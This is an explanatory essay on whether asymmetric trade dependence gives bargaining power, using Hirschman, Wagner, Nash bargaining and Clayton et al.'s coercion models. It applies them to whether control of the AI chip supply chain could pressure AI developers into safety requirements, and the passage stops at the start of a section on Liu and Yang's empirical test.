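# Whether asymmetric economic dependence gives bargaining power, and its use on chip suppliers and AI developers

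## Dependence, trade stakes and the AI chip supply chain

Asymmetric economic dependence exists when ending a trading relationship would hurt one party more than the other. Economists and political scientists have long treated it as a source of leverage, the ability to impose a loss that another party would make concessions to avoid. Embargoes, export bans and many tariff threats rely on this idea. So does a newer hope that governments could use their hold over the few firms that make advanced computer chips to get AI developers to accept safety rules. Whether that could work depends first on what makes one trading partner stronger than another, and the two common measures of that can disagree.

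The first measure is the trade stake, the total value a party gains or sells through a relationship, whether or not it could replace that value. On this view, the side that earns more has more to lose, so the side that earns less is stronger. The second measure is dependence, what a party would lose if the relationship ended and it switched to its best alternatives.

Suppose country A earns $100 million a year by selling a metal to country B, whose factories earn $40 million a year by using it. A has the larger trade stake, so B has the advantage by the first measure. If the trade stops, A finds other buyers and still earns $90 million a year, while B's factories switch to a poorer metal and earn only $10 million. A loses $10 million and B loses $30 million, so A has the advantage by the second measure. B would pay up to $30 million a year to keep the trade going, while A would pay at most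 $10 million. If A could earn only $50 million from other buyers, it would lose more than B and the advantage would switch to B, even though both trade stakes would be the same as before.

Trade stakes are popular partly because anyone can look them up in customs statistics. Dependence is how much one side would lose if an existing relationship ended. The political scientist David Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, admits that this makes dependence hard to measure. He still prefers it because people discussing world affairs have used the word in this sense for centuries.

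### Hirschman's two effects

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic statement of the idea that asymmetric economic dependence gives bargaining power. Hirschman described two ways in which trade adds to a state's power. The supply effect is the strength a country gains from imports such as oil, metals or food, above all in war. The influence effect is the pressure it can put on a partner that has come to rely on the trade, by threatening to stop it.

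Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the east and southeast, among them Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia. In the 1930s Germany steered its trade towards these countries and often paid more than the world price for their exports. This gave it food and raw materials from places that a naval blockade could not easily cut off, which was the supply effect. It also produced the influence effect. Each neighbour came to sell a large part of its exports to Germany but made up only a small part of Germany's trade, so a break would have hurt the neighbour far more than Germany. The high prices helped, but Hirschman denied that influence required them. It was enough that the neighbours gained from the trade and had no equally good alternative.

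Hirschman used a country's "gain from trade" to mean its dependence on trade, which is narrower than the trade stake the phrase suggests. In a passage that Baldwin quotes, Hirschman equates the gain with the impoverishment that a stoppage would cause. Baldwin adds that a country can depend heavily on trade as a whole without depending on any one product or partner.

The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a column carried by interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect at work again in countries that stockpile rare earths, shift trade towards friendly states and try to make their own semiconductors. These measures also weaken other states' influence effect, since a country with a stockpile or a second supplier loses less when the first supplier stops selling. Both sides can therefore change how dependent one is on the other, and a government that uses its leverage openly gives its partners a reason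 to reduce their dependence.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

The harm from a stoppage also changes as a country adjusts to it. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability in *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of their 1977 book *Power and Interdependence*. Sensitivity is the cost an outside event imposes before a country changes its policies, and vulnerability is the cost that remains afterward. If two countries each import 35 percent of their petroleum, but only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is far more vulnerable to a price rise.

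The two rankings can reverse. Keohane and Nye imagine three oil importers hit by the same price rise. The one that suffers most at first adopts a new energy policy and soon reduces its losses almost to zero. Another suffers less at first but has no such policy available, so it keeps paying the higher price. Anyone who ranked the countries by their losses in the first months would pick the wrong one as the weakest.

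Soviet grain purchases between 1972 and 1975 drove up American grain prices sharply, so the United States was sensitive to what Moscow did. But if the trade had ended, the United States could have stored the grain, let domestic prices fall or given more away as food aid, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. Keohane and Nye conclude that the United States could use grain in its diplomacy, as long as the interest groups that profited from the sales did not take control of the policy.

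For the same reason, they warn against judging vulnerability by import shares alone. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but judging its vulnerability also required knowing what substitutes would cost and how long they would take to obtain.

Vulnerability is thus close to dependence as defined above. Baldwin would go further and stop using the word "interdependence" for sensitivity. Following the economist Richard Cooper, he points out that trade often responds strongly to small changes abroad because buyers can easily switch between foreign and domestic goods, so high sensitivity can be a sign of low dependence. His objection is sound, but sensitivity still matters to anyone making a threat. If a replacement takes ten years to build, the cost "before adjusting" lasts for ten years, which is longer than most governments stay in office.

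### Power over whom, to do what

Keohane and Nye claim only that being less dependent gives one side a resource. They expect much of it to be lost in bargaining, because the weaker side may be more united or more willing to suffer. *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman's 1978 critique of his own earlier book, argues, according to Baldwin, that a dependent country may make up for its weakness by caring more about the outcome. A dependent country may also stop bargaining altogether. The American embargo of 1940–41 hit a real Japanese vulnerability, and Japan responded by attacking Pearl Harbor.

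Baldwin argues that power is a relation between parties, so any claim about it has to specify whom the power is over and on what issues. For example, the United States might depend on Saudi Arabia for oil without depending on it in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

He uses Japan as an example. If Japan depends on Saudi oil, then by definition Saudi Arabia can make Japan burn less oil. Only evidence can show whether Saudi Arabia can also change Japan's position on the Arab–Israeli conflict. A threat to cut off oil would be more effective coming from Saudi Arabia than from Egypt, on which Japan did not depend, but even the Saudi threat might not change Japan's policy. Politics has no equivalent of money, which converts one economic resource into another. Success is also hard to observe, since Japan might adjust its position before anyone asks it to.

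A state that can stop a company from getting chips cannot necessarily decide how the company tests its models, though much loose discussion of chips overlooks this. The stronger side may also have used up its advantage already to get better terms of trade.

### From lithography to AI developers

AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, train them on large numbers of specialised chips called AI accelerators. Making an accelerator begins with lithography, in which a machine prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest features. A fabrication plant uses these machines to turn a design into working chips. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly enough to avoid idle time. The company that sells an accelerator under its own name usually designs it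 and has other companies manufacture it. Cloud companies buy accelerators in bulk, install them in data centres and rent them out, including to many AI developers.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collects market shares for each of these stages. The table also lists the main firms and the states with jurisdiction over them.

| Stage | Main firms | Home jurisdiction | Market share |
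|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | ASML 100% |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC; also Samsung, Intel | Taiwan; South Korea, United States | Taiwan 92% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | TSMC 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (first two), United States | Largest firm about 57%; all three 100% |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia; also AMD, Google | United States | Largest firm 86% |
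| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | Top three 63% |
| AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta; DeepSeek, Alibaba | United States; China | Largest provider 19% of usage |

These figures are not equally reliable. Akimitsu presents the chip figures as 2025 market data, but credits Taiwan's 92 percent to a 2021 report. The 86 percent for accelerators is based on analysts' estimates and refers to a firm the paper does not name, almost certainly Nvidia. The 19 percent comes from a single day in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, and it excludes everyone who goes to a developer directly.

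The overall pattern would hold even with large errors in any of them. Akimitsu compares the stages with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each firm's share of a market, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174, while cloud computing scores 1,410 and model usage about 1,150. A government looking for a firm that AI developers cannot easily do without will find one among the suppliers of machines and chips. Marciniak (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that smaller models and rented computing make it easier for developers to enter the market, but that a company working at scale still needs advanced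 chips and large clouds.

But market share, like the bauxite figure, does not measure dependence, because the harm from a cut-off need not rise in proportion to the supplier's share. The harm depends on whether the stage is a chokepoint, meaning an input that has very few suppliers and no good substitute, and for which a substitute would take a long time to build. EUV lithography is a chokepoint, since a chipmaker that ASML turns away has no other seller. Memory is a less clear case, because a buyer refused by one of the three firms can go to the other two, if they have capacity to spare and their governments allow it.

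Trade stakes are an even worse guide to dependence, as gallium shows. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, but the sums traded are tiny, and the metal makes up a negligible part of the cost of the chips that need it. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics, that a 1 percent rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1 percent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If an input is a thousandth of the cost, doubling its price adds a tenth of one percent, which chipmakers would barely notice. But if the gallium stopped coming, they could not make those chips at any price.

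No country has the whole AI chip supply chain within its borders. The United States comes closest to controlling it because it has the leading chip designers and cloud companies. It also claims authority abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to foreign-made goods produced with American technology or software. But many frontier models are developed outside the United States. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025, and American organisations released 68. American law does not govern how a developer in China tests its models, so the United States can influence such a developer mainly through the hardware the developer wants to buy.

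### Security requirements and safety requirements

Governments have so far used that hold mostly to impose security requirements, which are conditions meant to keep chips or models from rivals, smugglers or thieves. Examples include the US restrictions since October 2022 on sales of advanced AI chips to China, and licences that forbid buyers to resell. Safety requirements are conditions on how AI models are built, tested or released, meant to prevent serious harm from the models themselves. An example would be a rule that developers must check, before releasing a new model, whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.

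Denying chips to a rival and getting a developer to meet a safety requirement call for different kinds of power. A ban denies the chips directly, without the rival's agreement. A safety requirement works only if the developer changes its behaviour in a way it would not have without pressure or payment, so cutting off the chips means the policy has failed. For the threat to work, the developer has to believe that the chips will keep coming if it complies and stop if it doesn't, and somebody has to be able to check whether it has complied. A long record of successful chip bans would therefore provide little evidence about whether control over chips can get developers to make safer models.

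Conditions are also harder to enforce when the supplier is far from the developer in the supply chain. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. ASML sells to TSMC, TSMC manufactures for Nvidia, Nvidia sells to a cloud company, and the cloud company rents to the developer. A Dutch condition on how the developer tests its models would have to pass through four contracts, and each seller would have to enforce a rule about another company's product against a customer it wants to keep.

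## When the less dependent side can win political concessions

The party that could more easily do without a trade can usually get a better price. Political concessions, meaning changes in the partner's policy or conduct, depend on the same advantage, so a party that has used all of it to get a better price can't get concessions too. Many writers nevertheless assume that the advantage brings both. Bargaining theory shows how large the advantage is and when a party would prefer a concession to money.

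### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide the gain from a deal. Each party has an outside option, which is what it can get if they reach no agreement. The rule selects the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. If they are dividing money, and each values an extra dollar as much as the last, then each gets its outside option plus half of what is left after both outside options are subtracted from the total.

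Suppose trade between A and B is worth a combined 100 a year. If the trade stops, A can earn 40 elsewhere and B can earn 10. Agreement therefore adds 50 to what they could earn apart. Each gets half of that, so A gets 40 + 25 = 65 and B gets 10 + 25 = 35. The product of their gains is 25 × 25 = 625. An equal split of the 100 would give A a gain of 10 and B a gain of 40, for a product of 400.

A gets more because it needs the deal less. Each extra unit that A could earn elsewhere raises its share by half a unit and lowers B's by the same amount.

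Once A and B have settled on 65 and 35, each would lose 25 if the trade ended. They are now equally dependent, even though A still has a much better outside option, because the price already reflects that advantage.

### Wagner's argument

Keohane and Nye (1987), in *Güç ve Karşılıklı Bağımlılığı Yeniden Ele Almak*, the Turkish edition of an article looking back at their book, repeat their claim that asymmetries in interdependence are the likeliest source of influence between actors, and say that this part of their analysis draws on bargaining theory. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, applied bargaining theory to the claim and concluded that it does not follow. A less dependent country gets political influence only if trading economic resources for political concessions leaves both sides better off than bargaining over the economic gains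 alone. This does not depend on how unequal the relationship is or which side is more dependent.

To see why, suppose in the same example that A, having got its 65, also wants B to change a law. The change would be worth 8 to A but would leave B 12 worse off. A could threaten to end the trade, but its ability to walk away is already why it gets 65 rather than 50, and ending the trade would now hurt A as much as B. A would therefore have to pay B to change the law. B would want at least 12 and A would offer at most 8, so the law stays as it is.

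A could instead ask B to give up its law from the start, as part of the price. But whatever deal they reached, both would be better off if B kept its law and paid A 10 instead. A would get 10 rather than 8, and B would lose 10 rather than 12.

Wagner points out that his conclusion requires only that the outcome be Pareto optimal, which means that no other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. It does not depend on the equal division of the gain in Nash's rule. If A bargained so hard that it took 45 of the 50, leaving B with 15 in all, A would still prefer money to the new law.

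If the figures are reversed, so that changing the law is worth 12 to A and costs B only 8, the change raises the total from 100 to 104 and the gain over the outside options from 50 to 54. Each side gets 27 more than its outside option, so A ends with 67 and B with 37. In money, A takes 55 from the trade instead of 65, and B takes 45 instead of 35. A has therefore paid B 10 for the change, and each side is better off by 2.

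Finally, suppose the outside options were swapped, so that A could earn only 10 elsewhere and B could earn 40. A would then be the more dependent side, and trade alone would give A 35 and B 65. A would still buy the law that is worth 12 to it and costs B 8, for the same price of 10, leaving A with 37 and B with 67. It would still not buy the law that is worth 8 to it and costs B 12. Swapping the outside options changes how much each side earns but not which concessions they trade.

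Wagner claims only that dependence does not determine whether a country will give way, so dependent countries may still do so. He also separates his argument from Hirschman's later point about how much the weaker side cares. Wagner's conclusion would hold even if both sides cared equally.

The argument casts doubt on Hirschman's view that Germany could have gained influence over its neighbours in the 1930s without overpaying them. If Wagner is right, Germany had to give up something it could otherwise have kept, and paying more than the world price is an obvious way to do that. Wagner draws a similar conclusion about tariffs, which a large country can often use to push down the prices foreigners charge it. If the country sets its tariff at the most economically beneficial level, it can no longer use that trade for political influence.

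### When money cannot change hands

All of this assumes that A can take its advantage in money, which governments often cannot do. In much of world trade, competing firms set the prices, and trade agreements limit the tariffs and export taxes that a government might use to claim a larger share. Cash payments between governments are also awkward, because voters in the paying country tend to see them as tribute.

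Suppose market prices or trade rules fix the split at 50 each, and neither side can pay the other anything on top. A cut-off would cost A 10 and B 40, so A has an advantage it has not used. To keep the trade going, B would accept any demand that costs it less than 40, including the law that costs it 12 and is worth only 8 to A. A would prefer money, but B cannot pay it, so A takes the law and ends with 58, while B ends with 38.

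Nash's rule gives the same answer. The product of the two sides' gains over their outside options is 400 without the law (10 × 40) and 504 with it (18 × 28).

If A is the more dependent side, it wins neither law. B would lose only 10 from a cut-off, so it refuses a law that costs it 12. The law that costs B 8 and is worth 12 to A also fails, because it would leave B only 2 better off than with no trade and reduce the product of the two sides' gains from 400 to 104. The table shows the four cases.

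| Outside options of A and B | The concession | Do they agree if money can change hands? | Do they agree if the split stays at 50 each? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | Worth 8 to A, costs B 12 | No | Yes |
| 40 and 10 | Worth 12 to A, costs B 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 and 40 | Worth 8 to A, costs B 12 | No | No |
| 10 and 40 | Worth 12 to A, costs B 8 | Yes | No |

When the two sides can pay each other, the outcome depends only on how much the concession is worth to the side that receives it and how much the other side loses by making it. If they cannot change how they divide the gains from their relationship, the outcome in these cases depends on which side would lose more from a break. The old belief that asymmetric dependence brings political influence is therefore right about relationships in which something stops the less dependent side from charging more.

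Recent work by economists mostly starts from relationships of this kind. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, applies Nash's rule to a country whose rival threatens it with a trade crisis. If the crisis would cost the defender L<sub>D</sub> and the rival L<sub>R</sub>, the concession x is the one that makes (L<sub>D</sub> − x)(L<sub>R</sub> + x) as large as possible, which gives

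x = ½(L<sub>D</sub> − L<sub>R</sub>).

With losses of 10 for A and 40 for its partner, the concession is worth 15, so asymmetry clearly matters. But 15 is also exactly the amount that moves an equal split to 65 and 35. By making the threat, A gets what fixed prices had kept it from charging. If A had already negotiated a share of 65, each side would lose 25 and the concession would be zero. Kranz and Wagner agree on how the bargaining works but disagree about the price at which it starts.

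The formula also leaves out the choice that interested Wagner, which is whether the defender concedes cash or policy. Kranz assumes that the rival gains as much from a concession as the defender loses, so conceding 15 in cash is equivalent to conceding 15 in policy. In practice, the rival's gain and the defender's loss can differ greatly.

Kranz adds a social norm against giving in to coercion, which Wagner left out. A public that resents the threat will put up with some shortages before it blames its own government. If B's public tolerates the first 20 of its losses, the concession falls from 15 to 5. If it tolerates the first 30, A gets nothing, although the economic damage to B is the same.

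*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) describes the limit on any demand as a participation constraint. The target will comply only if doing so leaves it no worse off than refusing and being punished. The slack is how much better off the target is before meeting the demand than it would be after refusing and being punished. This is the most that anyone could demand, whether as a higher price, a transfer of technology or a change of policy. B's slack is 40 when the split is equal, and 25 when A already takes 65.

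This shows how much A could demand, but it does not rebut Wagner, whose argument is about what A would choose to demand. Because B's slack is limited, A gains more by demanding money than by demanding the law. A law that costs B 12 uses up 12 of the slack and brings A only 8, while a payment of 12 uses up the same amount and brings A 12.

### Measuring what each side would lose

Applying these formulas to real countries requires estimates of the losses. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, estimate them for every pair among eighty economies. Their model cuts off trade between one pair at a time, holds prices fixed, and lets buyers and sellers shift 70 percent of the lost trade to other partners. In the model, a break between the United States and Mexico would reduce Mexico's economic activity by 10.9 percent and that of the United States by 0.6 percent.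 They treat the gap between the two countries' losses as the stronger country's power.

Those percentages are hard to use in a bargaining formula. Bhattathiripad and Veetil find that large economies appear powerful almost entirely because the same lost dollars are a smaller fraction of a larger economy. Nash's rule, however, gives the same division whatever units each side uses to count its own gains. If both governments valued every dollar equally, the division would not depend on what fraction of each economy a billion dollars represents.

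The percentages matter only if each dollar lost does more harm as the total loss grows. That is plausible, since a deep recession hurts a government more than many small losses that add up to the same amount. But this is an assumption about politics, which a model of trade flows cannot confirm.

Wagner warned against equating a seller's power in the market with its power over a government. Where producers have political influence, a government may value the gains from trade less than the market does. In an oil shortage it can value them more, because consumers who face rationing may press it so hard that it would concede far more than the price of oil suggests. A supplier that already charges the market price may then still have some unused bargaining power over the government, even if it can get nothing more from buyers.

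### Making a costly threat believable

B would make a concession worth up to 40 to avoid a cut-off only if it expected A to stop trading otherwise. Suppose the split is 50 each, A makes its threat, and B refuses. A can now keep trading and earn 50, or stop and earn 40. A would lose 10 by stopping, and that would not by itself change B's law, so B can refuse safely if it knows this.

The same weakness can appear in ordinary bargaining over prices. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers, and both lose from every delay. If they are equally patient, and A can earn its 40 only by leaving for good, they split the 100 almost equally, and A's threat to leave has no effect because it gets about 50 by staying. To get 65, A must be able to earn its 40 during the dispute and then return to the deal. That is often realistic for trade between states, which can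 stop and resume, but less so for a customer who will sign a long contract with another supplier.

One solution is for A to make it hard for itself to back down. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) made the classic argument that the power to constrain an opponent can come from the power to bind oneself. A government might pass a law that triggers sanctions automatically, or stir up its own public until any retreat would look like appeasement. Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into a series of small ones. Stopping a tenth of the trade costs A only 1 and shows B that A is willing to go on.

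*Economic Exit, Interdependence, and Conflict* (Crescenzi 2003) models threats that harm the side making them if it backs down. A challenger demands something unrelated to the trade and threatens to end the trade if the target refuses. If the target refuses, the challenger either ends the trade or withdraws its demand and suffers an audience cost, which is damage to its standing at home and abroad. If the challenger ends the trade, the target can still give in, or the dispute can become a military conflict. Crescenzi lists Wagner among the theorists whom students of conflict have neglected, but his model has no bargaining over the price, so it belongs with the cases in which the division of the gains from trade is fixed.

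The target in this model gives in when its loss from ending the trade exceeds a threshold of (1 − p)V − c, where V is what it would lose by meeting the demand, p is the challenger's chance of winning a conflict and c is what the target would lose from the fighting itself. If B would lose 12 by meeting the demand and 2 from fighting, and each side has an even chance of winning, the threshold is 6 − 2 = 4. B would lose 40 from a cut-off, so it gives in, whether or not A would lose more. To that extent, Crescenzi also treats asymmetry as less important than it seems.

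Crescenzi goes further and argues that the challenger succeeds even when it could not bear its own losses from a break, because the target gives in before the break happens. This holds only if backing down would hurt the challenger badly, since a target that expects the challenger to withdraw has no reason to give in. If we leave out the military stage, A's threat in our example is believable only if A would lose more by backing down than the 10 it would lose by going ahead. Crescenzi's statistical tests do not resolve this because they concern conflict between states, not concessions. He finds that interdependence is associated with more low-level disputes and fewer serious ones.

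Reputation can also make a costly threat worth carrying out. Cutting off B costs A 10, but if three other partners then each make a concession worth 8 that they would otherwise have refused, A comes out 14 ahead. A gains less if those partners respond by finding new suppliers. Clayton and colleagues show that firms that expect a cut-off move production home in advance. Promises of aid have a weaker effect of this kind, because they do not make refusal worse for the target.

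A also deals with B every year, so a cut-off could be temporary. Stopping trade for three months would cost A 2.5 and B 10. If B then gave way, a law worth 8 a year to A would repay A's loss in under four months. The threat is therefore reasonable if A expects B to give way soon. But B can see that A is losing money too, and may hope to outlast it.

After changing its law, B earns 38 from the trade and could earn only 10 without it, so A could return with another demand costing B up to 28. B might therefore refuse a first demand that it could easily afford, because it does not believe A will stop there. A has to make B believe both its threat to end the trade and its promise to demand nothing more, and measures that make the threat believable may not help with the promise.

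### Patience, private information and linkage

Nash's rule in its simple form treats both sides as equally patient. In Rubinstein's model, when offers follow each other quickly, each side's share of the gain is proportional to the rate at which the other side loses value from delay. If A is four times as impatient as B, it gets only a fifth of the gain of 50. Added to the 40 it would get without a deal, this gives A 50, an equal split despite its better outside option. Wagner notes that the side with less need of a deal may still be in more of a hurry. A government with a strong economy, for example, may have little time before an election.

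The calculations above also assume that each side knows the other's outside option. If both knew everything, they would settle at once and nobody would carry out a threat. Theorists therefore attribute haggling, delay and stoppages to what the parties do not know about each other.

Suppose the split is 50 each and B may have a secret stockpile that would reduce its loss from 40 to 15. A demands a concession that would cost B 20. B should accept if it has no stockpile and refuse if it has one. But if B has no stockpile, it has good reason to pretend that it does, and A may be unable to find out without stopping the trade. Both can then lose money in a dispute they would have settled if A had known whether B had a stockpile.

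A side can offer a concession on another issue instead of money. Suppose again that A is the more dependent side, the split cannot move, and A wants a law that is worth 12 to it and costs B 8. A cannot pay in cash, but it can lift an import quota, which costs A 5 and benefits B by 9. If they trade the law for the quota, A gains 7 and B gains 1. Wagner cites earlier work by the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett on linking issues in ways that benefit both sides.

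Clayton and colleagues give a real case in which the United States offered India access to commercial nuclear technology, and in exchange India took part in efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States obtained this rule about a dangerous technology by offering something India wanted.

Linking two markets can also strengthen a threat, because a target that could bear losing one may not be able to bear losing both. But if prices in each market already reflect A's full advantage, threatening to close both gets A nothing more.

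### Why a government may take the money

The argument applies to any demand for something other than money, including a demand that a company test its products more carefully. Suppose a government controls an input that a foreign company badly needs, and sincerely wants a safety rule that is worth 8 to it but would cost the company 12. The government could instead ask for 12 in another form, such as a factory in its own country or a share of the revenue from chip sales. If it can get those things, it will prefer them to the rule. Both sides would also prefer a payment of 10 to the rule, so they can easily agree to drop it. This hurts the people the rule would have protected, who usually have no part in the negotiation.

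The outcome depends on the value the government itself places on the rule, which may be much less than the rule's value to the world. If the rule costs 12 and is worth 8 to each of three countries, it is worth 24 in total, but a government negotiating alone would count only its own 8 and take the money.

A government might still insist on the rule instead of money. The law may forbid it to take payment, or the negotiating agency may have a duty to enforce safety and no way to keep the revenue. If the government can collect only part of what its bargaining advantage is worth, it can use the rest to ask for the rule. The rule may also cost little to follow. This last reason seems the most promising because it does not depend on obstacles that a later government could remove.

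The price of the input also matters, because a company that already pays almost as much for its chips as they are worth to it gains little from buying them. It would accept a costly condition only if the seller cut the price, so the seller would bear the cost. In that case, a government that attaches such conditions to its own firms' exports is asking those firms to give up profit, whether the buyer is a company or another state.

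A government with little leverage can also use the argument. Suppose a government would suffer more than a company if the two stopped dealing with each other, and a testing rule would cost the company 2 and be worth 5 to the government. The government cannot credibly threaten much, but it can offer the company something worth between 2 and 5, such as a public contract or faster permits, in return for accepting the rule, and both will be better off.

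## Why scarce substitutes matter more than the volume of trade

In the bargaining examples above, each side's loss from a cut-off was an assumption. In a real trade, the buyer's loss depends on what it could get instead and how soon.

### What a dominant supplier can demand

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a powerful country, the hegemon, that sells inputs to firms abroad. Governments move first and set taxes, subsidies and limits on what their own firms buy. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It may demand money or changes in what the firm buys, and in a variant of the model it demands political concessions from governments. A firm that refuses loses every input the hegemon controls.

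The firm accepts only if

V − T ≥ V<sub>0</sub>,

where V is its profit if it keeps its inputs and changes its purchases as asked, T is the payment, and V<sub>0</sub> is its profit if it refuses. This is the participation constraint again. Suppose a foreign bank earns 100 with American payment services and 70 without them. The United States can demand up to 30. If it also tells the bank to drop a customer worth 12, it can demand only 18 in money.

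The hegemon's power equals the difference between the two profits. If the bank could earn 95 with another country's payment services, the United States could demand only 5, no matter how much the bank had been spending on American ones.

Threats are more credible in the model than they often are in practice, because the model assumes each firm is so small that the hegemon loses nothing by cutting it off. That assumption is reasonable for one bank among thousands, but a government also hurts its own firms when it cuts off a whole country or a customer that buys a large part of an industry's output.

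### The cost of losing a supplier

To calculate the gap, economists usually start with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a buyer switches between versions of an input. If one version's price rises 1 percent relative to another's, the buyer's purchases of it fall by about σ percent relative to purchases of the other.

In the standard model, the cost P of a bundle of these versions satisfies

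P<sup>1−σ</sup> = the sum of a<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub><sup>1−σ</sup> over all suppliers k,

where p<sub>k</sub> is a supplier's price and a<sub>k</sub> reflects how useful its version is. Each supplier's term, divided by the whole sum, equals its share of the buyer's spending. Removing a supplier with share s therefore leaves 1 − s of the sum. Solving for P shows that the cut-off multiplies the cost of the bundle by

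(1 − s)<sup>−1/(σ − 1)</sup>.

Clayton and colleagues write the same expression as (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)). Their ω is the hegemon's share of spending on foreign versions only, so the expression gives the rise in the cost of imports, and a buyer with domestic suppliers loses less than that.

The table gives the multiple for three values of σ. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services and 6 for everything else.

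| Supplier's share | σ = 1.78 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 11.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 46.6 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

The multiple rises steeply near full control because it depends on how much supply remains outside the supplier's control. When a supplier's share grows from 45 to 55 percent, the alternatives shrink by less than a fifth, from 55 to 45 percent of the market. When its share grows from 85 to 95 percent, they shrink by two-thirds, from 15 to 5 percent. At 100 percent, the formula gives an infinite cost.

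Domestic suppliers considerably reduce the harm from losing a foreign supplier. Suppose σ is 3, imports make up 20 percent of spending on the input, and the elasticity between domestic and foreign versions is 1.5. (Clayton and colleagues also set this elasticity at half of σ.) Losing a foreign supplier that provides half of the imports then raises the input's overall cost by 7 percent. The increase is 17 percent if the supplier provides 85 percent of imports, and 25 percent if it provides 95 percent.

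*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), an article for general readers, concludes that a supplier with 95 percent of the market can dictate terms, whereas at 85 percent the buyer has meaningful options. It adds that an alternative with a tenth of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure.

This depends on the formula's assumption that the remaining suppliers can sell any quantity at the old price, which suits payment systems better than chip factories. If a supplier with 95 percent of a market stops selling, and the buyer's total spending stays the same, the others have to deliver twenty times as much as before. If the lost supplier had 85 percent, they have to deliver almost seven times as much. Clayton and colleagues say they are describing the medium run, after firms have had time to adjust. For an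 input whose production takes years to expand, the early losses would be much worse than the formula suggests. The error is greatest for a cheap input such as gallium, where the risk to buyers is a shortage rather than a higher price.

### Threatening several inputs at once

The hegemon in the model threatens to withdraw everything it controls. It can also enlist foreign companies that rely on its own firms. The United States, for example, can press SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, to join its financial sanctions.

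The most valuable partner in a joint threat is the supplier the target would otherwise turn to. Suppose two countries each supply 45 percent of a buyer's imports of the same material, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 3. If one of them stops selling, the cost of those imports rises by 35 percent. If both stop, it rises by 216 percent, about three times the sum of the two separate increases, because the buyer would have turned to the second country after losing the first. Steel and payment services do not replace each other in this way, and in the formula Clayton and colleagues use for their main estimates, the proportional losses from finance and from goods are added together.

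A joint threat can also benefit the target. China's Belt and Road programme offers developing countries packages of loans, infrastructure and manufactured goods, and a borrower that defaults risks losing them all. That gives the borrower a stronger reason to repay, so it may be able to borrow more. China can then ask for a concession in return for the larger loan.

### Where American and Chinese power lies

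Clayton and colleagues use 2019 trade data to estimate how much profit firms in each country would lose if the United States or China cut them off. American power is greatest over Mexico, and finance is an important source of it. Chinese power is greatest over Singapore and Vietnam, and almost all of it comes from manufacturing.

They repeat the exercise for two coalitions. The American one includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Britain, and the Chinese one includes Russia and Iran. The first two columns of figures below are the average shares they report. The last two come from putting those averages and the elasticities they use into their formula.

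| Who cuts off supply | Share of imported finance | Share of other imports | Loss of profits | Part due to finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 9% | 2.5% | 43% |
| American coalition | 78% | 54% | 17% | 40% |
| China | 5% | 12% | 2.2% | 10% |
| Chinese coalition | 5% | 16% | 2.9% | 8% |

Finance accounts for only 5 percent of spending in this calculation but about 40 percent of American power. The American coalition controls three and a half times as much imported finance as the United States does alone, but its financial power is six to seven times as great. The losses look larger than they are because profits are only about a fifth of national income in the model.

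The result for finance also depends heavily on the low elasticity of 1.78, which comes from rough estimates. If the elasticity were 3, the American coalition's financial power in the table would fall by about 70 percent. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree widely about such elasticities, and they publish results for a range of values.

The data would also miss most chokepoints in the chip industry. The main estimates put all goods and non-financial services into one group, and even the detailed version has only 45 industries, so Chinese rare earths are grouped with products that are easy to replace. The estimates also exclude Chinese parts inside goods that other countries export. They are more useful for comparing finance with manufacturing than for judging whether a country could cope without a particular chip material.

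### Whether power brings concessions

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, test whether countries behave differently when one comes to depend more on the other. To measure country A's power over country B, they take the share of B's imports that comes from A for each type of good and subtract the share of A's imports that comes from B. They then average these differences, giving more weight to goods with a low trade elasticity, for which buyers cannot easily switch to another country.

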